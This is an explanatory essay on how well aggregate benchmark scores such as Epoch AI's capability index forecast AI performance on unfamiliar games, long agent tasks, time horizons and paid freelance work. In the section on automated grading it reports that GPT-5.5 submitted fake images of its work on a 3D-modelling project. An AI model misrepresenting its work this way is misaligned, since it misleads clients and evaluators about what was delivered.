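Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs. The models could take notes between games and knew that only the final fifth would count. They scored far below an experienced human player, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

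The models kept making the same basic mistakes. Players lose cards through "fatigue", and the in-game day ends when their deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for a player choosing moves at random. The models also tried few of the possible starting decks, even though the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. A strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide that Epoch AI wrote later helped more.

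GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored somewhat better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which were released about a year earlier, as an aggregate score would predict. However, Epoch AI thought that GPT-5.2 might be about as good as GPT-5.5. The newer models improved on the older ones by playing better at the start. The aggregate score therefore gave some guide to how well a model would first play the game, but after a year of rising scores, models still showed no ability to improve with practice.

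Epoch AI interpreted the results as evidence that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". It thought focused training could probably improve their play and that developers hadn't prioritized it. That reading fits the contingent account of why benchmark scores rise together. The conclusion was reasonable in July, but Astra weakened it two months later.

Astra scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou. It did so by exploiting one very powerful card, which let it avoid much of the game's planning. Other models had played the card without using its full potential. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the approach was legitimate because the best human player had used it too. Epoch AI banned the card anyway to measure broader learning. In its checks, the ban made no significant difference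 to the scores of several other leading models.

Astra's published score now comes from runs without the card. According to Epoch AI, leading models beat the median person on average and occasionally match the best, so the card probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. Even so, the episode shows that a single discovery can transform a score. On the S-curve behind the ECI, scores change smoothly with capability, which poorly describes a game with one winning trick.

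The human comparison is fairly rough. Epoch AI recruited 15 people through its designers' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out. The best participant achieved all 21 objectives. Participants earned a bonus for achieving ten objectives, which Epoch AI labelled "better than AI" when the experiment began in July.

By October there was also clearer evidence that models learned from practice. Epoch AI compared models' best scores after eight practice games with their best scores when they had only two games in total. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models gained between two and three. In July, gains measured this way had been close to zero or negative.

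Memory settings also affected these scores. Models have to summarise their history when it gets too long, and summarising sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Each change equals two or three objectives, about as much as several models gained from practice. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, praised how the game was built but argued that the set-up did not bring out models' full ability to learn.

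Epoch AI plots each model's score on the game against its ECI, along with the score the index would predict. The comparison helps identify models that are unusually good at the game, but it doesn't test whether the ECI can forecast performance on a new task, because the predicted scores depend on models' results on the game itself. EBR-bench is also now one of the 59 benchmarks behind the ECI, so a good result at Earthborne Rangers raises the ECI used to predict that result.

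### Secret puzzles, a popular game and invented languages

In *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), Epoch AI tries to keep a task unfamiliar by hiding what it is. The benchmark has 100 positions from a puzzle-like variant of a well-known game, and the model has to find the single best move in each. Epoch AI doesn't name the game or publish the prompt, any example positions or models' answers. This makes it hard for developers to prepare, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how unfamiliar the puzzles are. Models probably know the original game, and the format closely follows Epoch AI's chess puzzles. The benchmark, too, is now part of the ECI.

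SpireClimb, another Epoch AI benchmark, is based on the card-battling video game Slay the Spire and its sequel. It tests novelty less well because people have written about the original online for years. The results show how much difficulty can vary within one task type. Months before Epoch AI's October report, leading models could barely beat the game. By October they won at least 90% of the time at the easiest setting but no more than 20% at the hardest. A forecast of performance level that ignored the setting could have been very wrong.

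In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to five older or smaller models and asked them to write or translate, without giving examples of correct output. The languages' rules deliberately went against ordinary English. A search of eight large collections of training text found only one of 19 phrases from the prompts and answers, in unrelated contexts.

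In one task, the researchers listed letter pairs that are rare in English. When they showed GPT-4o the list and asked for an ordinary story, rare pairs made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in its typical output. When they told it that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the figure was 57%. GPT-4o was evidently following the instruction, not just copying unusual text from the prompt. Some models also produced exact translations in harder tasks. A Llama model that had not been trained to follow instructions showed little sign of using the new language in its stories.

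This shows that models can follow some rules they are very unlikely to have seen before. We can learn little from it about aggregate scores, because Zimmerman and colleagues chose the five models for variety and did not compare their results with any general measure. Even ranking the models is hard. In the story task, OLMo used more rare pairs than GPT-4o after the researchers cleaned up the outputs (71% against 57%), but fewer before the cleanup (33% against 57%). Using more rare pairs also doesn't necessarily make a better story in the new language.

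### How long a task stays unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure what people can do that models can't, and Epoch AI looked for a game at which models would "start out weak" but could improve. Neither was chosen as a typical example of unbenchmarked work, so low first scores are expected, and they probably make models look worse at new tasks than they are on average. Later gains can mislead in the opposite direction, because scores that start near zero have far more room to rise than scores on tests that models can already do.

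Selecting hard tasks needn't change which of two models does better, so in principle a forecast of their order should still hold. Training on similar tasks is a bigger problem. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers' models have been trained on large amounts of material resembling its two earlier benchmarks. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model correctly matched numbers to colours in the puzzles, although the prompt hadn't explained which number stood for which colour.

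Developers could also train on material resembling ARC-AGI-3. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which should limit the benefit of practising on the public set. But training on many invented games might teach a model to explore, guess the goal and test its guess. OpenAI says its harness changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement doesn't cover Astra's training.

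EBR-bench gives some reason to think Astra's improvement was broader. Epoch AI published the benchmark only two months before Astra's release, so OpenAI had little time to train for it. The benchmark is also a card game with a long rulebook, which has little in common with coloured grids. Large gains on both fit the deep account, but training on a wide variety of games could also produce them, and outsiders can't currently tell which happened.

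The March results on ARC-AGI-3 are the least likely to reflect special preparation, but models scored too low to test whether the aggregate score ranked them correctly. By the time they scored high enough, the public games had been available for months.

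## From benchmark scores to agent tasks and paid work

In paid work, it is often less clear than in a game what the rules are and when the task is finished. A client may describe a job in two sentences, attach ten files, and reject the result for a reason nobody wrote down. Researchers have compared aggregate scores with results on long software tasks, and have tested models on freelance projects and the daily work of AI companies. The scores are fairly good at predicting which model will do better, but much worse at predicting how much of the work a model can do.

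### Why long tasks are different

Errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of finishing a task with n steps is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for 10 steps and 13% for 100. It finishes half its tasks when they are about 34 steps long. If its error rate falls from 2% to 1%, that length doubles to about 69 steps, although its score on a test of single steps would rise by only one percentage point.

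Real agents can fix some of their mistakes, especially when something alerts them to the problem, such as a failed test in programming. An agent writing a report gets no such warning if it answers the wrong question. The harness also matters more on long tasks because it determines what the agent can remember and which tools it can use.

People also judge work by standards that automatic tests miss. *SWE-bench* tests check whether a change to a program works, but the program's maintainers also care whether the code is readable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief news summary, reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed these tests, citing poor code quality and broken project conventions.

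### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

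Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how this worked for METR's set of 228 software tasks. Typically about four engineers attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. It then fitted a curve for each model:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

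Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, a reflects the model's strength, and b is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records that METR found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. The longer horizon is 5.5 times the shorter one, or 2.45 doublings. Over that range, the log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to 0, so b, the drop per doubling of task length, is about 0.57. At that rate, GPT-5 should still complete about 15% of tasks eight times as long as its 50% horizon.

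### Converting capability into hours

Ho and colleagues tested whether their general capability score predicts these horizons. They fitted a line to a random sample of about 60% of the models in METR's data and checked it on the rest. The score predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85.

Single benchmarks generally did worse. Only 18 of the 38 had enough models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-Bench Verified had a negative R², even though it and METR's tasks both test software work. With so few models, that result may be a fluke, but it is another reason not to assume that the most similar-looking benchmark forecasts best.

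The fitted line gives this conversion, in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5 has a capability C of 2.65, so the exponent is 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58, or 5.20. The predicted horizon is e^5.20, about 181 minutes, which is a third longer than METR's figure of 137. The formula also does reasonably well for other models:

| Model | Capability | Predicted horizon (minutes) | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) |
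|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 | 4 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 92 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 | 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 137 |

Some of these models may have been used to fit the line, so the table is more an illustration than a test. The models in METR's data also have horizons ranging from seconds to hours, which raises the R².

Small errors in capability produce large errors in the predicted time horizon, which is measured in hours. The error in the GPT-5 prediction equals 0.08 capability units, or less than two months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found. An error of 0.5 units would put the predicted horizon off by a factor of more than six in either direction.

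The conversion has held up fairly well since then. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 is 16 points above GPT-5's, which implies 3.2 doublings and a horizon of about 21 hours. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 implies about 64 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new METR figures that put public models' horizons at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

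A rule from 2025 therefore gave a horizon of the right size even after horizons had grown roughly twelvefold. The growth rates are also similar, since Ho and colleagues' figures imply that horizons double about every four months and Kinniment and colleagues estimate every 3.6 months. But the conversion relies on results from models that had already attempted METR's tasks, and no such results would exist for a new type of task.

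### How exact the hours are

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their absolute lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than others by as much as individuals typically differ.

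Known corrections also move the horizons in opposite directions. Counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28% to 47% in that reanalysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the task lengths could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% reduction remains plausible.

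Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Forecasting agents from release dates

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tried to predict agents' benchmark scores before the underlying models existed. They used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. They extended the trend in the leading models' ratings to a future date, then used an S-curve to convert the expected rating into a benchmark score.

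They first tested several versions of this method on 38 existing models and six question-and-answer benchmarks, using earlier models to predict the scores of later ones. For leading models, the typical error was 12.5 percentage points when they predicted scores directly from release date, 9.5 when they used the Elo rating as a middle step, and 8.2 when they used the first principal component of benchmark scores instead. They chose Elo for the real forecasts because nearly all leading public models had a rating, but many lacked the necessary benchmark results.

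They then forecast performance on three agent benchmarks, which cover software repair (SWE-bench Verified), cybersecurity (Cybench) and machine-learning research engineering (RE-Bench, where a score of 1 is the expert baseline).

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple harness | January 2026, best public harness | Target score | Expected date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
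| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1 | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The target dates assume the best public harness for the first two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. With the simple harness, the expected date for reaching 90% was January 2028, nearly two years later than with the best public one.

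The SWE-bench forecast was quite accurate. A commenter on tdo's post put the best score at about 75% in August 2025, and the forecast curve implies a score in the high seventies for that month. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, so the forecast of 87% for January was probably a few points too high, which is within the method's typical error.

The central forecast for RE-Bench also looks plausible. Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, although those tasks differ from RE-Bench's. But the forecast's interval of almost eight years is too wide for most planning. Even these forecasts started from other models' results on the same benchmark, 17 of them for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench.

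### Professional documents and freelance projects

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test models on paid work, but their results suggest very different levels of ability. For GDPval, professionals compare a model's document with one by an experienced person in their own occupation, without knowing which is which. In the results OpenAI released with the test in September 2025, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's on nearly half the tasks. GPT-5 did worse than Opus 4.1, despite having a higher aggregate capability score.

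A month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of its projects to an acceptable standard. The index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, describes work in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio production. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

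The gap between the two tests is probably due in part to their different tasks. Most GDPval tasks require a single document, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve 72 file types and may require the agent to operate specialised software. The index also counts only complete, acceptable projects.

By July 2026, the scores had risen considerably:

| Model | Projects completed acceptably | Maximum spending per project |
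|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 |

All three models did better than every model tested before them, as one would expect from rising aggregate scores. Fable 5's lead is harder to interpret because the evaluators gave it a higher spending limit to allow for its higher prices. It also attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still well ahead.

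The newer harness probably helped all three. It included a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Some of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from better harnesses and bigger budgets.

A time horizon would have predicted these results poorly. The news summary of METR's research gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, slightly longer than the median freelance project. If that horizon applied to freelance work, the model should have completed roughly half the projects, but it completed 4.17%. Time horizons also assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI agents, and the evaluators found that this was not reliably true of these projects.

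### A good ranking with the wrong numbers

An AI judge can rank models correctly and still misjudge their ability, as an attempt to automate the Remote Labor Index's grading shows. The evaluators adjusted the judge to match human judgements of older models, then used it on new ones. It ranked the new models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, which would put both near 20%. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its work, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file.

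This is a reason to be cautious about Wan and colleagues' benchmark of artificial work requests, which also relies on an AI judge. The benchmark is useful evidence of how models rank across occupations, but its scores may be a poor guide to how much of each occupation's work the models can do.

Epoch AI has run a smaller test on its own work, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the same standards as human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. Their ECIs are 164 and 166, so an aggregate score would have predicted a near tie, but not the 65%. That figure is the share of a grading rubric the models satisfied, and a report that meets two thirds of the requirements may still need a person to redo it.

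When models have close aggregate scores, even their ranking can fail to carry over to a specific kind of work. Astra scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' general index but 45 Elo points lower on the firm's test of work from 44 occupations, which means graders would prefer Sol's document about 56% of the time. A buyer choosing between the two for office documents would have done better to look at the specific test.

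Even when a benchmark ranks models correctly, a small rise in score might mean a huge gain in practical ability or hardly any, as *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out. METR's horizons partly avoid this problem because they use a unit people understand, but the freelance results suggest that the unit means much less outside the kind of work METR measured.

### Results from inside companies

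AI companies can test their models on work that needs doing anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It also reports that they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An aggregate score cannot show this difference between two kinds of work in the same company.

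*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from the ECI with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. An estimate for the leading model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes.

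The choice of 80% makes the gap look larger. METR usually takes a task's length from people who completed it, so nearly all its tasks are possible, but real research includes tasks that nobody could complete as written. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope estimated for GPT-5, this makes the 80% horizon 5.5 times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.6 times shorter. After correcting for this, a 33-fold gap would still be about sixfold.

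The 50% comparison shows a smaller gap in the same direction. If OpenAI's agents complete slightly under half of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on that work is probably two or three hours. METR's longest 50% horizon for a public model is about ten times that. Some of this difference could come from comparing different models, but much of it probably comes from unclear instructions and missing context.

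METR has also tested whether AI makes software developers faster. In a trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's February 2026 update suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI. These trials don't rank models, so they provide little evidence on whether aggregate scores rank them correctly. They do show that strong benchmark results and users' impressions can both be misleading about how much work AI saves.

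### Whether intelligence tests predict usefulness

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that benchmarks meant to measure intelligence, such as ARC-AGI, fail to predict which models people prefer or how well models do ordinary tasks. It compares models' results on two versions of ARC-AGI with their ratings on LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called, and their results on three practical benchmarks, which include answering questions and extracting information from text. Models that did better on ARC-AGI did not always do better on the other measures.

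The criticism is fair for a single puzzle benchmark but not for aggregate scores. Across 38 models, Pimpale and colleagues found an R² of 0.74 between Chatbot Arena ratings and the first principal component of benchmark scores. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.86, which would put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order if the scores follow a bell curve. Ho and colleagues also found that their capability score, which combines benchmarks, predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. Agreement would be much weaker among leading models with similar scores, which may explain some of the mismatches Dhar and colleagues found.

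Human preference also differs somewhat from usefulness. A visitor to such a site can judge whether a reply is clear and pleasant, but usually won't find out whether a building plan meets the client's needs. The Remote Labor Index is closer to what most people mean by useful work, and models scored far lower on it than one would guess from how much people like their answers.

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define it as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks:

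generality of model M = E[f_M(t)], with task t drawn from Q

f_M(t) is the model's performance on task t, and Q gives the probability of encountering each task. They also want evaluators to report how success changes with difficulty, because two models with the same average can be very different. One might fail only the hardest tasks while the other sometimes fails trivial ones, and an employer would probably prefer the first.

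This definition is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part unsolved. An aggregate score is already roughly this kind of average, with Q set by whichever benchmarks exist. Dhar and colleagues prove that evaluating a system on n tasks tightens a bound on its error for future tasks by a factor of about √n, provided the tested tasks are a random draw from the same Q as the future ones. Benchmarks are not a random draw from paid work, so adding more of them would not necessarily improve forecasts of performance on that work.

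### Work that a computer cannot check

The gap between benchmark scores and useful work may depend largely on whether a computer can check the result. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is easy to get for code and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but warns that performance may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

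METR's November update included some of these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but the results contrast sharply with a 27-hour horizon on checkable work.

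Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly, but think that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations. If they are right that the chasm is growing, estimates of useful work based on aggregate scores would become less accurate over time, because most benchmarks have answers that a computer can check. The same rise in score would bring less and less improvement in open-ended work.

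Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Newer models may well remain better than older ones at open-ended work, even if the gap between their performance on open-ended and verifiable work widens. An aggregate score could then keep ranking models correctly while increasingly overestimating how much open-ended work they can do.

Evaluators can measure open-ended work more directly by using judges who already assess people's work. Epoch AI cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI models' proofs by the same criteria as students' proofs. It suggests similar tests with law reviews, academic conferences and short-story competitions. Each test would be slow and cover only one profession, but it would show whether the work was good enough for people who had no reason to design the task for automatic grading.

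## Whether predictions survive a change in how models are trained

The rule for converting ECI points into time horizons worked for more than a year, even though developers changed their models a great deal in that time. But such a rule is based on existing models, and applying it to later ones assumes that a given capability score still means the same performance on each task. A new training method can break that assumption by helping with some tasks much more than others.

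### Equal difficulty for every kind of model

The formula behind the ECI gives each benchmark a single difficulty and slope for every kind of model. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. In a human exam, it means two people of equal ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whatever group they belong to. A question that violates this shows "differential item functioning". For example, a mathematics problem about cricket scores might be harder for students who have never watched the game than for equally able students who have.

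A made-up example shows how this can make a forecast wrong. Suppose a mathematics benchmark and a common-sense benchmark both have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A new training method lowers the difficulty of the mathematics benchmark to −2 for models that use it, but leaves the difficulty of the common-sense benchmark unchanged. Model A uses the old method and has a capability of 0.5. Model B uses the new method and has a capability of 0.

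| | Mathematics | Common sense | Capability estimated from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (old method) | 62% | 62% | 0.5 |
| Model B (new method) | 88% | 50% | 0.8 |

The estimates in the last column use the old difficulties for both models, so B's success at mathematics is counted as general capability. A capability of 0.8 implies a score of 69% on each benchmark, which is 19 points too low for mathematics and 19 too high for common sense.

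Suppose an untested task depends on common sense and has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The forecast for B would be 69%, when it should be 50%. The forecast would also put B ahead of A, although A is better at the task. If three of the four benchmarks used to calculate the score tested mathematics, the forecast for B would be 79%.

Detecting such a change requires some tasks whose difficulty has stayed the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) addresses this problem in translated benchmarks. It uses the questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages as anchors to put English and each other language on one scale. No tasks are obvious anchors for comparing training methods. B's scores would look the same if the new method had raised B's capability to 2 and made common sense harder. The scores can show that the difficulties of mathematics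 and common sense have diverged, but not which one changed.

### From bigger models to trained agents

Until about 2022, developers improved models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text, but even this helped more on some tasks than on others. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns fitted S-curves to the scores of 4,395 open models. Model size explained 52% of the variance in scores on a test of humorous changes to names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying.

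Instruction tuning then taught models to carry out requests instead of just continuing a text. It probably made some benchmarks easier without affecting others much. The leaderboard Kearns used takes the answer letter to which a model assigns the highest probability, so even a model that can't follow instructions always gives an answer. Such a model can fail to answer when a test requires a written reply, which may be why the Llama model without instruction tuning did badly on Zimmerman and colleagues' invented-language stories.

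Reasoning models arrived in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Their long reasoning should help more with a multi-step proof than with recalling a date. Since then, developers have also trained models as agents that use tools over long tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares testing such a model without tools to testing a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. A benchmark's difficulty can therefore depend on whether a model was trained to use a code interpreter or has to work without one.

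### How reasoning models changed the trend

Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. It fitted a straight line to each group, using only models that set a record for their group when they came out. The fits used 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

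Extending the trend line for non-reasoning models to December 2024 would have given an expected ECI of about 134, with a 90% interval reaching up to 139. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that month, more than eight points above the forecast, which equals about 16 months of progress at the old rate. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released two months later, scored only 137.6. The forecast would have been fine for non-reasoning models but much too low for reasoning models.

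The date of the change is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports rates of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. That analysis used data back to December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer around the same time, so the faster progress can't be attributed to visible reasoning alone.

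The newer trend has held up reasonably well so far. Extending it beyond its last data point in June 2026 gives an ECI of about 165.5 for early September. GPT-6 Astra came out that month with an ECI of 166, although it did far better on ARC-AGI-3 than an aggregate score suggested. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, near the top of the 90% interval. Training on long agent tasks has not caused an obvious second break in the ECI, but a smooth overall trend can hide large changes in performance on particular tasks.

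### The jump on ARC-AGI-1

Earlier models' scores on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, were a poor guide to how well reasoning models would do on them. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Extending that trend would have given a score in the single digits for the end of 2024. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 76%. OpenAI had trained the preview on the benchmark's public examples, but the version of o3 it released in April 2025 still scored 53% at medium effort.

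An aggregate score would have helped only if the forecaster had known how capable o3 would be. At the old rate of progress, the best model of April 2025 would have had an ECI of about 136, which corresponds to a score of 14% on Epoch AI's curve for ARC-AGI. o3's ECI was 147, which corresponds to 58%, close to its actual score of 53%. Most of the error in this reconstruction therefore comes from underestimating the model's general capability.

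That overstates how well a forecaster could have done, however, because Epoch AI had reasoning models' ARC-AGI scores when it estimated the curve. Someone forecasting in the summer of 2024 would have had mostly scores near zero, which are of little use for estimating a benchmark's difficulty. They couldn't have known whether a more capable model would score 15% or 60%, even if someone had told them its future ECI.

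### A benchmark that did not speed up

If each benchmark keeps the same difficulty and slope, faster growth in capability should speed up progress on all of them, at least in log-odds. Epoch AI checked four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index based on the second version of WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months.

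For the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

WeirdML may therefore be a real example of another skill lagging behind mathematics. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If that skill did lag, a forecaster who used the old relationship between capability and WeirdML scores would have overestimated how well reasoning models would score. But only about a year of WeirdML results predate reasoning models, so a modest acceleration would have been hard to detect.

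### Whether the general factor has weakened

A new training method could also make benchmarks agree less with each other, which would weaken every forecast based on an aggregate score. Krakauer looked for this in the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from February 2019 to December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing. For four benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming, the study applied principal component analysis to each period separately:

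| Period | Main development, according to Krakauer | Models | Variance on first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | Scaling and early human feedback | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | Very large models | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | More competition and specialised designs | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | Reasoning models | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models became more specialised. But the 64% figure, for reasoning models, is close to meaningless on its own because it comes from only four models. With that few, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were completely unrelated. With three models, as in the earliest period, it would explain about 72%. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models to test for a second factor.

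The fall from 92% to 80% rests on only slightly more data. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.73. For any one pair of benchmarks, a change of that size between samples of eight and seven models is less than one standard error. Krakauer added a test of expert science questions, and the average score rose from 59% to 80% between these two periods. A narrower range of scores near the top of the tests could therefore have lowered the correlations even if the models were no more specialised.

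Krakauer also removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the average should be about −1/4 even without any trade-off. Removing a component that weights five benchmarks almost equally forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero, so if one benchmark is above the model's average, the others must average below it.

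Another result is stronger evidence of stability than Krakauer suggests. As Krakauer added newer models to the data, the direction of the first component in the five benchmarks never turned by more than 6.4 degrees at one step. Two directions that far apart have a cosine of 0.994, so the component weights the benchmarks almost identically before and after the turn Krakauer calls "the great rotation".

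### Separating capability from size

A general factor might still predict performance after training methods change if it reflects a real ability that the new methods also improve, but it might not if it mostly reflects something the old models had in common, such as the benefits of size. Kearns argues that standard analyses fail to separate size from capability. When models differ mostly because of their size, the largest factor can end up measuring size, and it may stop predicting well once developers find other ways to improve their models.

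Kearns analyzed 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. An ordinary factor analysis with five factors attributed 72% of the shared variance to one factor, which was also related to the number of parameters (R² = 0.47). In a second analysis, Kearns allowed model size to influence the capabilities directly and converted scores to a form of log-odds adjusted for guessing, so that an S-curve linked capability to raw scores. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so no single factor dominated.

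The dominant factor seems to have broken up because of the S-curve, rather than because it was largely a proxy for size, as Kearns concludes. Converting the scores without adding any information about size gave almost the same split, of 41%, 37% and 14%. This is still a warning for forecasters, since the same data can appear to reflect one general ability or two depending on how the analyst treats the scores.

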